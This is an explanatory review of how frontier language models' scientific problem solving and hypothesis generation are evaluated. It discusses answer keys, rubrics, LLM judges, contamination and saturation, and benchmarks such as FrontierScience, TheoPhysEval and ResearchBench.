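# Measuring scientific reasoning and hypothesis generation in frontier language models

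## What is measured and where the right answers come from

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write by training on very large collections of text. Since late 2024, the leading developers have trained many of their models as reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Scientists use these models to search the literature, analyse data and suggest what to study next. They often use them as agents, which are language models that take many steps towards a goal using tools such as web search and code execution. Some developers claim the models can do more than this. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it relayed early testers' reports that the model could generate and critically evaluate new hypotheses.

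A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a scientific question that some observation could show to be wrong. An arithmetic test can be graded against known answers, but nobody knows whether a new hypothesis is right when it is first proposed. Anyone measuring hypothesis generation therefore needs a substitute for the answer key, and many disagreements about the results are about the choice of substitute. Researchers call whatever a score treats as the right answer the ground truth, even when it may be wrong.

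### Solving, generating and evaluating

In one invented case, the lakes in one valley turn green with algae every August. The lakes in the next valley stay clear, although they get the same rain and the same fertiliser from the same kind of farms.

Solving a posed problem could mean working out how much phosphorus a green lake holds in August, given its volume and what flows in and out. The question contains everything the model needs and has one right answer. Generating a hypothesis could mean explaining why only some lakes turn green, without being told which facts matter. Critical evaluation could mean judging whether a report is sound when it attributes the colour to fertiliser because the green lakes are full of phosphorus. A good evaluator would point out that the clear lakes get the same fertiliser.

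A model may be good at one of these skills without being good at the others. It could do the phosphorus calculation perfectly but, when asked for a cause, suggest fertiliser because that is the usual explanation for green lakes. A second model might propose a better hypothesis, that mud on the lake floor releases old phosphorus when the deep water runs out of oxygen, but then accept the first graph that seems to support it. A third might find flaws in every proposal but never produce one itself.

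Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and problem solving. *SciEvalKit* (2025), a testing toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sorts 23 scientific benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules) by the ability they test. Twelve test knowledge and one tests hypothesis generation. High scores on simple analysis also do not carry over to harder kinds. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions about data sets, sorted by the kind of claim involved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 95% of the descriptive questions correctly, 53% of the causal ones and 35% of those that asked for a prediction. Checking that code runs and returns the requested number does not show that the number supports the claim.

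### What raters mean by a good hypothesis

Studies often rate hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and testability. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists to rate hypotheses written by models, so they had to define three of these qualities precisely enough for all the raters to apply them. They defined novelty as how much an idea adds to the material the model received, feasibility as the extent to which one could design a concrete experiment to test it, and probability as how likely the idea is to be true before anyone runs that experiment.

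Other researchers define these criteria differently. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) defines feasibility as whether anyone could realistically carry out the idea with the resources available. An experiment that needs a new particle accelerator fails on that definition but might do well on the other. A hypothesis is testable, in the strict sense, if it names an experiment that could refute it. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) scored testability out of ten, but its prompt required every system to fill in a form with seven fields. The scores mostly reflected the form, and every system averaged between 7.7 and 7.9.

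The qualities also conflict with each other. "Warm weather speeds the growth of algae" is almost certainly true, easy to test and very old, while "a virus is killing the tiny animals that eat the algae" is newer but much less likely. Precision can also conflict with probability. "Phosphorus from the mud causes the blooms, and the mud releases it once oxygen falls below one milligram per litre" is far easier to refute than "phosphorus from the mud causes the blooms", but it cannot be more probable, because it is true only if the shorter claim is. Bao and colleagues found the conflict between novelty and probability in their ratings. The closer a model's idea came to the rater's own published hypothesis, the more feasible and probable the rater thought it, and the less novel. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting such qualities separately because a single score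 conceals the trade-offs.

Novelty also depends on what everyone else is proposing. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models for new hypotheses that would extend published papers. By their measure, ten hypotheses from one model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas on a set of materials-science papers, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. A rater who sees one proposal at a time cannot detect this overlap.

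### One question, six answer keys

The lake question can become a test item in at least six ways, depending on where the examiner gets the ground truth.

**Some questions have a known answer**, such as which nutrient the iron in a lake's mud releases when the deep water loses its oxygen. The answer, phosphorus, is in any textbook on lakes, and marking takes no judgement. But the question already mentions oxygen and mud, and thinking of them is the hard part. The format also affects scores. Shi and colleagues set every question both with and without a list of options. On questions about mechanisms, GPT-5.4 got 83% right with the options and 47% without them. On causal questions it did worse with the options, getting 41% right compared with 53% without them.

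The right answer can come from a published hypothesis. Suppose a paper from last spring proposed the mud explanation. The examiner removes the hypothesis, gives the model the background and the puzzle, and compares its proposal with the paper's. *MAIL* (2026), a system that generates hypotheses in chemistry, uses this method as a practical substitute for testing ideas that are new today. However, a model that gives a different but correct answer scores nothing. *AInstein* (2025) suggests that this could happen often. On research problems from 1,214 machine-learning papers, models succeeded more than 70% of the time but matched the published solution at most 19% of the time. Engineering problems have many solutions, so the gap may well be smaller for scientific puzzles that have only one cause.

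In a hidden-mechanism test, the examiner might write a program that generates data for 500 imaginary lakes, in which algae grow according to an equation linking depth, oxygen and phosphorus. The model sees only the resulting table, with some noise and a few irrelevant columns mixed in. Shi and colleagues built 50 data sets of this kind. The examiner knows the right answer for certain, and no paper contains this table. However, the table already has a column for every cause, so the model doesn't have to think of what to measure, as a lake scientist would who suspected that the mud affected the algae.

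**Expert opinion.** Five lake scientists rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them. This method works for ideas that no paper contains, but raters disagree. Bao and colleagues calculated from the reviews of 26,731 conference submissions that two reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ratings can also change after an idea is carried out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by either an expert or a language model, and reviewers' scores then fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts'.

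**A later experiment.** Researchers could pump oxygen into the bottom of half the green lakes and see whether those lakes are clear in August. Of the methods on this list, this comes closest to what scientists mean by being right. It also takes a summer and a good deal of money per hypothesis, so people test the few they like best and learn nothing about the rest. Even if a lake cleared, oxygen might not be the cause, because pumping also stirs the water. Materials science has the same bottleneck. Bisht and colleagues note that when Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by its GNoME system, laboratories had independently made 736 of them. A cheaper variant is to have the model forecast an experiment whose result is not yet public, though that tests its judgement of someone else's idea.

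**Conditions set by a scientist.** A lake scientist lists what any acceptable answer must do: name a source of phosphorus inside the lake, explain why the bloom comes in August, explain why neighboring lakes are clear, and state a measurement that would refute it. Several different proposals could meet all four conditions, including false ones. The virus idea would fail the first condition even if it were true, because the conditions reflect only what the scientist thought of.

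The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovering a finding requires a documented finding, checking a claim against data requires the data, and automated attempts at refutation require a test that someone can run now. None of these substitutes can quickly check hypotheses that have no such finding, data or test. Those hypotheses have to wait for the experiment, and they are often the most worth having.

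### Rubrics and model judges

A list of conditions like the lake scientist's is called a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score each condition separately, from holistic ones, which give the whole answer a single score. People are slow at checking thousands of free-text answers against a rubric, so researchers usually have another language model, called an LLM judge, do it.

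How far to trust the judge depends on what it has to decide. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a fairly small model and human annotators (two of the paper's authors) marked the same 664 rubric items as satisfied or not, and agreed on 89.3% of them. Bao and colleagues gave judges the harder task of rating novelty, feasibility and probability under the same instructions as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, and the judges' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The contrast still makes sense, because a judge can check whether an answer names a source of phosphorus inside the lake by reading it, while judging whether the idea is new requires knowing what lake scientists have already thought of, including much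 that they never wrote down.

Using several judges is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubric wording increased LLM judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

### Leaked answers and worn-out tests

If the paper about the mud was in a model's training text, the model may simply remember it. Researchers call this contamination, and it covers close hints as well as full answers. Examiners try to avoid it by using papers that came out after the model's training, but that does not help with agents that can search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sorted these leaks into pages that reveal which benchmark a question belongs to, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. For one older medical benchmark,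 an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The overall effect on scores was modest, up to 4%. Tests that ask for a published hypothesis look more exposed, because the answer is in a paper's abstract, which search engines are good at finding.

Tests also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. They measure the crowding at the top with an index:

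S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the gap between them. To keep very large tests from dominating, they estimate SE using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. If the top and fifth models score 94% and 92% on a test of 400 questions, S is about 0.94, which they class as very high. They found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

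Scores can also cluster far below the maximum, which they call stagnation. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) may be an example. It gives agents data and a neutral objective, with no target paper to recover, and scores how well they support their own claims. Four agents built on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank. The agents ran and documented their analyses competently but lost marks on controls, robustness checks and falsifiability.

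### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerns construct validity, or whether a high score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of the ability they tested or did not define it.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) show that agents can often answer biology questions correctly without the evidence. They asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels in a data set, after deleting that gene from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing, named it anyway as the only option left, and got full marks. Zhang and Li then prepared versions of 18 biology questions with the evidence intact, removed or reversed. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate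 with the data and 83% accurate without it. Accuracy fell to 41% when a correct answer counted only if the agent also reacted to the removal and followed the reversal.

Zhang and Li grant that a scientist who sees data contradict settled biology is right to suspect the data, but they reply that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. For the ten questions that depended on particular genes, they also replaced the gene names with codes so that the agents could not rely on what they knew about each gene. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore read the data, but prior knowledge seems often to have overridden it. Ten questions is a small sample, but the increase is hard to explain otherwise.

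Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how agents reach their answers. Across more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, they report that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. They conclude that scoring outcomes cannot detect such failures. The figures are a weaker guide to current models because newer ones have overtaken the three tested. They are also weaker evidence because a Claude model did the labelling, so a finding about how language models reason rests partly on a language model's judgement.

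How a model reached a hypothesis matters less once an experiment has tested it. Chemists accept the ring structure of benzene even though August Kekulé said it came to him in a dream. Likewise, if the oxygen pumps clear the lakes, the mud hypothesis has passed its test, however the model arrived at it. Before the pumps go in, though, someone with money for one summer's experiment has to choose which hypothesis to test, and the reasoning is a large part of what they have to judge by. The criticism therefore applies most to tests with a fixed answer key, where a remembered answer and a derived one earn the same mark, and much less to laboratory results.

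Bisht and colleagues raise a different objection, which better scoring would not address. They argue that choosing a problem is a separate skill from solving one, and that current systems leave the choice to people. In all six versions of the lake test, a person had already decided that the green lakes were worth explaining.

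## Science questions with a known answer: FrontierScience and TheoPhysEval

Of the six kinds of test, questions with a textbook answer are the easiest to mark, but they also stop being useful soonest. The usual example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts with PhDs wrote to be hard to look up. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on it in November 2023, compared with 70% for experts. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

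Researchers have since looked for harder questions in different ways. OpenAI's FrontierScience tested its questions on the company's own models and dropped or rewrote the ones they could answer. TheoPhysEval, which physicists released in October 2026, asked specialists for the hardest problems in their fields and did not reject any because AI could solve them. The best score on FrontierScience's harder track was 25% when it appeared, while the best score on TheoPhysEval is 98%. Newer models explain some of the difference, but how each benchmark chose and marked its questions also matters.

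### FrontierScience

FrontierScience has an Olympiad track and a Research track. For the Olympiad track, 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote short-answer problems in physics, chemistry and biology. In one biology problem, cells receive a drug that blocks an enzyme they use to untwist DNA. The RNA copied from one gene is then about 2,000 letters long, instead of the 2,300 predicted by the gene's sequence. When the cells also receive a drug that loosens the packing of their DNA, most of the RNA is full length. Solvers must identify what mainly controls the length, and the answer is how fast the copying enzyme moves along the gene. A biologist who worked this out for the first time would be proposing a hypothesis. The model's task is easier because the problem's author chose two experiments that together point to one answer.

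Forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the Research track. Each problem is one that a researcher might have to solve as part of a larger project. Wang and colleagues say a problem should take at least three to five hours to solve, but their guidelines for writers give the same figure for drafting one. They did not test human experts on either track, so there is no human score for comparison.

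One chemistry problem is about plastics that conduct electricity. Those that carry negative charge are less developed than those that carry positive charge, and the problem describes a new candidate for the negative type. Chemists first build a soluble chain that does not conduct, then convert it to the conducting form with a weak base and a mild oxidant. The model has to explain why they used two steps, why they chose a molybdenum catalyst, how such mild chemicals can convert the chain, what makes the product conduct and why the approach matters.

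The rubric for this problem has ten items worth one point each. An answer earns one point for linking the flatness of the chain to the movement of charge both along it and between neighbouring chains. The conversion is harder to explain, because the base is too weak to pull hydrogen off the chain by itself. An answer earns a second point for proposing that the base and the oxidant first form a loose pair, called a charge-transfer complex, and identifying this pair as the key to the reaction. It earns a third for describing how the pair acts on the chain. An answer that proposed a different mechanism would lose the last two points, even if the mechanism were correct, but it could still pass with the other eight because Wang and colleagues count seven out of ten as a success.

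GPT-5 grades the answers, with instructions to follow the rubric even where the rubric seems wrong. It therefore only has to decide whether an answer meets each condition, which LLM judges do fairly well. Wang and colleagues report no meaningful difference between its grades and those of human graders, though they give no agreement rate. Scores also depend on the threshold, so a model that earned six points on every problem would score 0%.

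At least one independent expert reviewed each Olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each Research problem. If the writer and reviewer could not agree, the team discarded the question. The team published 160 of more than 700 problems, 100 Olympiad and 60 Research, and kept the others private to help detect contamination.

The writers also had to change any Olympiad problem that one of OpenAI's internal models solved, and to drop or heavily rewrite any Research problem on which a model scored well. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the test against OpenAI's models. Because the problems that were easy for the models are missing, the scores also do not estimate how often a model could help with the problems a scientist meets in an ordinary week.

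In the first results, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad track and 25% on the Research track. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad track, and the older GPT-5 tied for first place on the Research track. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 71% on the Olympiad track and 18% on the Research track. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 12% and less than 1%.

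When GPT-5.2 used more tokens on each problem, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad track and from 18% to 25% on the Research track. But o3 scored marginally lower on the Research track at high reasoning effort than at medium, which surprised Wang and colleagues. The drop is too small to show that the extra reasoning hurt o3's performance.

Scores on the Olympiad track have since barely changed. In May 2026, the top entry on Wizwand's *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad* leaderboard was a system of parallel agents, at 80%. GPT-5.2 was still second at 77.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 76.7%. The first and fifth entries were five points apart on 100 questions, which gives about 0.93 on the saturation index described earlier, a very high value. The 25% score on the Research track comes from models that are now several generations behind, so it is a poor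 guide to what current models can do.

It is odd that scores cluster at 75% to 80%, because models do better on real olympiads. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the problems from 13 recent competitions. They used LLM judges whose total marks for medallists on earlier exams had been within one point of the actual totals. Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, scored 28 out of 30 on the International Physics Olympiad of July 2026, so it could not have been trained on that exam. Chemistry scores were lower, at about 50 out of 60. The FrontierScience problems may be harder because their writers had to produce problems that a model got wrong. Some of the questions that remain may also be flawed.

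### CritPt and the audit of physics benchmarks

Faulty questions were common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks, each checking problems from their own subfield. Of 308 errors, 194 came from the question or its reference answer, 95 from the grading, and only 19 from the model. One problem asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The automatic grader gave the model no credit for answering P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

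The audit included CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges written by physicists and covering most areas of physics. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had reported scores of 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ansari and colleagues checked 56 challenges, repaired the faulty ones where they could and kept 54. The same models scored 87.5%, 78% and 55% on those 54. One repaired challenge was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but the original wording didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

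Bad wording accounts for only a small part of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 83% on the 56 challenges as originally worded. The auditors did not have the official solutions, so they marked it against solutions they had derived themselves. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which include the coding-agent tools they gave the model as well as the marking. The models kept the same order throughout, so the old scores were a better guide to the models' ranking than to how much physics any of them could do.

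The auditors did not look at FrontierScience, but its selection rule would tend to keep questions with wrong reference answers. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in. Expert review should catch many of these errors, but experts also wrote CritPt.

### TheoPhysEval

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, on subjects from competing viruses to quantum gravity. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The results are new and sometimes publishable, but none is a breakthrough. Some contributors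 used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the team cannot rule out that answers leaked.

They graded numbers to avoid disputes about whether two formulas are equal. One problem is to find how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a solid. A physicist would normally answer with a formula. In the test version, the agent gets values for the axion's mass and speed and for the solid's properties, including some it does not need, and must calculate the resulting rates.

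Each agent tried all the problems once with web search and once without, and could write and run code both times. The table gives the results Chandra and colleagues report, with their total costs divided by 50.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without web search | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 98% | 92% | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 92% | 92% | $4.81 |
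| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 68% | 62% | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 50% | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 42% | 52% | $6.23 at list prices |

The Flash models are built for speed and low cost, so the table is not a ranking of companies. Small differences between scores also mean little. Astra's 98%, from a single run on 50 problems, is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%. GLM did better without web access largely because of four linked problems about electrons in materials. It solved all four without the web, but with web access it made an early sign error that carried through the group and got all four wrong.

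The stronger agents did as well or nearly as well without the web, although many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. One problem uses notation that, according to Chandra and colleagues, no human could follow without reading the paper that defines it. Astra and Opus both solved it offline. The team concludes that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This is useful to a physicist who wants help with a calculation, but it makes a model's originality harder to judge.

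Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they checked with the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case, which raised its score. They do not say how many solutions were corrected.

Corrections of this kind favour the agent whose disagreements prompt them. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answer. The team also accepted more than one answer to problems whose wording left a convention unspecified. These are reasons to doubt the last few percentage points, but they could not account for most of the score, because the answers are long decimals or strings of whole numbers that two independent calculations are unlikely to share by accident. The corrections also show a limit of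 this kind of test. Once models calculate about as reliably as the people who write the answers, someone has to redo the work to find out who is wrong when they disagree.

TheoPhysEval covers one field, in which answers are unusually easy to check. Terminal-Bench-Science tests agents on research workflows from several sciences. OpenAI included it in the launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observed that in most of those charts the best OpenAI and Anthropic models reached similar scores, while OpenAI's cost much less to run. He also noted that developers choose which charts to show.

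### The black-string problem

In one of the 50 problems, which is two sentences long, the model must find the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. The string is in a four-dimensional spacetime that ends at two surfaces called branes, each tilted by an angle of π/10.

The Page time is when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing. In this branch of physics, entropy corresponds to the area of a surface, and the black string has two candidates. One passes through the horizon, and its area grows with time. The other runs out to a brane, and its area stays the same. The entropy S follows whichever is smaller:

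S(t) = min(A_horizon(t), A_brane) / 4G

Here G is Newton's constant. The entropy rises while the surface through the horizon has the smaller area, then levels off once the two areas are equal. The problem reduces to finding the time t at which A_horizon(t) = A_brane.

A physicist would probably start with a published paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions and rewrite its equations for four. The new equations have no closed-form solution and break down at both ends of the range. Physicists usually handle this by working out an approximate series near each end and then using a method called shooting, in which they guess a starting value, solve the equations across the range, and adjust the guess until the solution has the right value at the other end. They can then calculate the areas from the solution and use them to find the time.

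One author of the five-dimensional paper needed about a day to solve this problem, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents existed, other experts would have needed several days. Astra solved it for $1.78 with web access and $1.10 without. Opus also solved it both times, and the other three agents failed both times.

They failed in different ways with and without web access. With it, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without changing them. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves when the problem called for the areas of surfaces. Even Opus made a similar mistake on another problem. With web access, it took the particles' starting conditions from a related paper instead of the question, which it did not do offline. Like the agents that kept to textbook biology after the data had changed, the models relied on what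 was already known instead of what the problem said.

### Choosing what to calculate

Chandra and colleagues do not think the 98% score shows an ability to do physics research. A physicist must first build a theory, ask the right question about it and turn that question into a definite calculation, and TheoPhysEval starts after those steps. For example, the black-string prompt names the surfaces to compare, but much of the original insight was in seeing that those surfaces mattered.

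Bisht and colleagues made the same distinction between choosing a problem and solving one, and it is hard to dispute as a point about what the test measures. Chandra and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that current agents are bad at choosing. In their experience, agents that get stuck on a hard problem are not good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting one, and agents asked to come up with new problems dwell on details that physicists would find dull. They say that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

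Their results contain one piece of evidence, from the only problem that no agent solved. The agent gets a curve and must find an equation that would produce it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. Inferring a rule from data is much closer to forming a hypothesis than the task in the other problems, which is to work out what follows from a given theory. The problem is also close to a trick question, because the authors' solution includes fractional derivatives and a term that depends on the curve's earlier values, and they admit that calling this a "differential equation" stretches the phrase. However, they would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well. Each attempt cost about $16 with Opus and about 50 cents or less with Astra.

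In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the numbers. In that attempt it got the general idea right and failed at the more mechanical part, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the paper's argument, though one odd problem cannot settle the matter either way.

Ansari and colleagues tested agent systems of a type that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. This supports the view that a high score on closed problems does not carry over to research. But people had chosen these problems too, so the agents must have failed at some point in solving them, rather than in choosing what to study.

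In mathematics, a conjecture defines exactly what has to be proved, and a proof can be checked. An open problem in physics often leaves the researcher to decide what to idealise and what would count as an answer. This difference fits the part of the argument about turning a question into a definite calculation better than the part about taste. The evidence may soon be out of date, because the audit came out in September 2026 and tested models older than GPT-6 Astra.

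Cheap calculation could also make up for some lack of judgement in choosing questions. At Astra's prices, working through 100 candidate questions of this difficulty would cost about $230, so a physicist could afford to pursue many that lead nowhere. Someone would still have to decide which of the 100 answers were worth examining further, and scoring against a numerical answer key cannot measure how well an agent would do that.

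## Recovering hypotheses from published papers: ResearchBench

TheoPhysEval's problems start after a physicist has chosen what to calculate. Researchers can test an earlier stage by asking a model to recover a published paper's hypothesis from its background, as with the mud paper in the lake example. This method takes little work because each paper supplies both a question and an answer. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) applied it to 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines.

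### Background plus inspiration

ResearchBench relies on an account of discovery that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOOSE-Chem*, developed for a system that proposes chemistry hypotheses. They assume that most hypotheses combine a research background with one or more inspirations, meaning pieces of knowledge that nobody had yet connected to the problem. Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background was the problem of adjusting many layers of logistic regression from data, the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus, and the hypothesis was that the second could solve the first. In symbols, a hypothesis h is a function of the background b and k inspirations:

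h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

In chemistry, k is usually between one and three. Going straight from b to h looks hopeless, so Yang and colleagues split the probability of doing so into smaller steps:

P(h | b) ≈ ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) · P(hⱼ | b, iⱼ, hⱼ₋₁)

Here, I is the literature to search, and hⱼ₋₁ is the draft hypothesis so far, which is empty at the start. The first factor is the chance of finding the next inspiration, and the second is the chance of working it into the draft correctly. Since the search produces many candidates, the system must also rank them.

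Liu and colleagues call retrieval, composition and ranking a sufficient set, because a model that did all three perfectly would make the discovery. This is true only for hypotheses that fit their assumption. They support the assumption with research on creativity and conversations with scientists in several fields, but their method could easily miss exceptions because it looks for inspirations only among the papers that an article cites. For example, if a lake scientist first suspected the mud after noticing that the deep water smelled of rotten eggs, that inspiration would not appear in any reference list.

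### One paper through three tasks

One of the 1,386 papers proposes a film that absorbs terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light. A language model extracted the paper's research question, which was how to design a terahertz absorber that is tunable, easy to make, sensitive and effective in several frequency bands. It also wrote a short survey of the background and picked out three cited papers as inspirations. One describes a detector made from a Dirac semimetal, a type of material with tunable optical properties. Another describes a grating that traps infrared light in two bands, and the third is "Perfect metamaterial absorber". Automated checks then tested whether each inspiration was necessary and whether the set was complete. The extracted hypothesis is that a grating made of an aluminium-copper-iron quasicrystal, which is a semimetal, will absorb terahertz waves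 perfectly in several bands when it sits on gold.

Five doctoral students compared 62 extractions with the original papers. They found serious faults in five, minor faults in six and no faults in the other 51 (82%). The students worked in physics, chemistry, materials science and astronomy, so nobody checked the papers in law, business or mathematics.

In the retrieval task, the model sees the question and the titles and abstracts of about 75 papers. The absorber's three inspirations are mixed in with closely related papers, others from the same discipline and some from unrelated fields. The model chooses three papers from each group of 15, then three from those it kept. Choosing at random would find 4% of the inspirations.

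The composition task gives the model the correct inspirations. The model drafts several ways of combining them with the question, criticises its drafts and merges the best parts. A judge scores the result out of five by how many of the published hypothesis's key points it contains. Suppose the absorber's key points are the quasicrystal, the grating and the way the film absorbs the waves. A model that proposed a graphene grating absorbing in the same way would have two of the three key points and score three. A score of five requires all the key points and no useless additions.

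In the ranking task, the model compares the published hypothesis with 15 decoys, one at a time, and sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues generated the decoys from wrong inspirations or from only some of the right ones. A decoy for the absorber might use the grating but leave out the semimetal.

| Model | Inspirations found in final three | Composition score, % of maximum | Ranking accuracy |
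|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45% | 54% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen Plus | 43% | 57% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | not reported | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 40% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 46% | 56% |

These models date from 2024, and only the Gemini model in the table is a reasoning model, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The differences between the tasks are more useful. Retrieval hardly improved with size beyond the small Llama model, while ranking varied widely. Chance on the ranking task is 50%. Many models did poorly partly because they favoured whichever hypothesis came first. Llama-3.1-8B picked a different hypothesis in 92% of pairs when the order changed. Llama-3.1-70B instead chose the decoy in both orders in 53% of pairs.

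Liu and colleagues think the retrieval scores show that models know of connections that scientists have missed. Their examples only partly support this. One involves the paper "Perfect metamaterial absorber", which anyone designing an absorber would want to read. In another, GPT-4o had to find inspirations for a cheap material that removes a dye from water. It correctly chose a paper on removing contaminants from water with iron-loaded charcoal, which is almost the same problem. It also correctly chose one on making silver nanowires, which is a much less obvious connection, but the score counts both choices equally.

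Success on separate tasks also overstates what a model could do from start to finish. If a hypothesis needs two inspirations and a model finds each 46% of the time independently, it finds both 21% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested their whole system on 51 chemistry papers. When they supplied the right inspirations, chemists gave the system's best proposal at least three points out of five for 43 papers. When the system had to search 300 papers for the inspirations, its best proposal scored that well for 21 papers, and no proposal got full marks.

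The same experiments give a reason to distrust automated marking. When proposals were generated from the supplied inspirations, GPT-4o gave the best one full marks for 28 of the papers, while the chemists did so for nine.

### Newer models with less help

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2026 on a harder version of the task. Each model saw only the titles and abstracts of a paper's references, with no research question, and had to propose five distinct hypotheses. Other models judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's idea. Across 643 papers, mostly from machine learning and journals in the Nature family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average match rate, at 13.3%, compared with 12.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

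These rates understate the models' performance. Each paper has one main idea, so a model that offers five distinct hypotheses is unlikely to match it more than once, which limits its rate to about 20%. The best single models produced at least one match for about 55% of papers.

Chen and colleagues also had four models review one another's proposals and used a tournament to choose five of the 20 candidates. This raised the match rate to 36%, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only to 57%. Most of the improvement came from repeating the right idea more often on papers where a single model would have found it. The system may be better at selecting promising ideas, but a scientist gains little from a second version of the same idea.

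### When a different answer is also good

The main objection to all these tests is that a model loses marks for a good hypothesis that differs from the published one. One example in ResearchBench concerns delivering the cancer drug dacarbazine to breast tumours. The published hypothesis was to attach the drug to carbon quantum dots and coat them with exosomes (tiny packages released by cells) from breast cancer cells. GPT-4o also put the drug on carbon dots but proposed placing them in a gel that responds to the acidity of tumours. Its hypothesis got two points out of five even though, according to the explanation of the score, the extra components could be helpful. Nobody had tested whether the gel would work less well.

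Ranking has the same weakness. One question was about how giant black holes and their galaxies grew together in the early universe. GPT-4o ranked a decoy about gas flowing in from companion galaxies above the published claim that some galaxies grew faster than their black holes. Liu and colleagues count this as an error, but both statements could be true.

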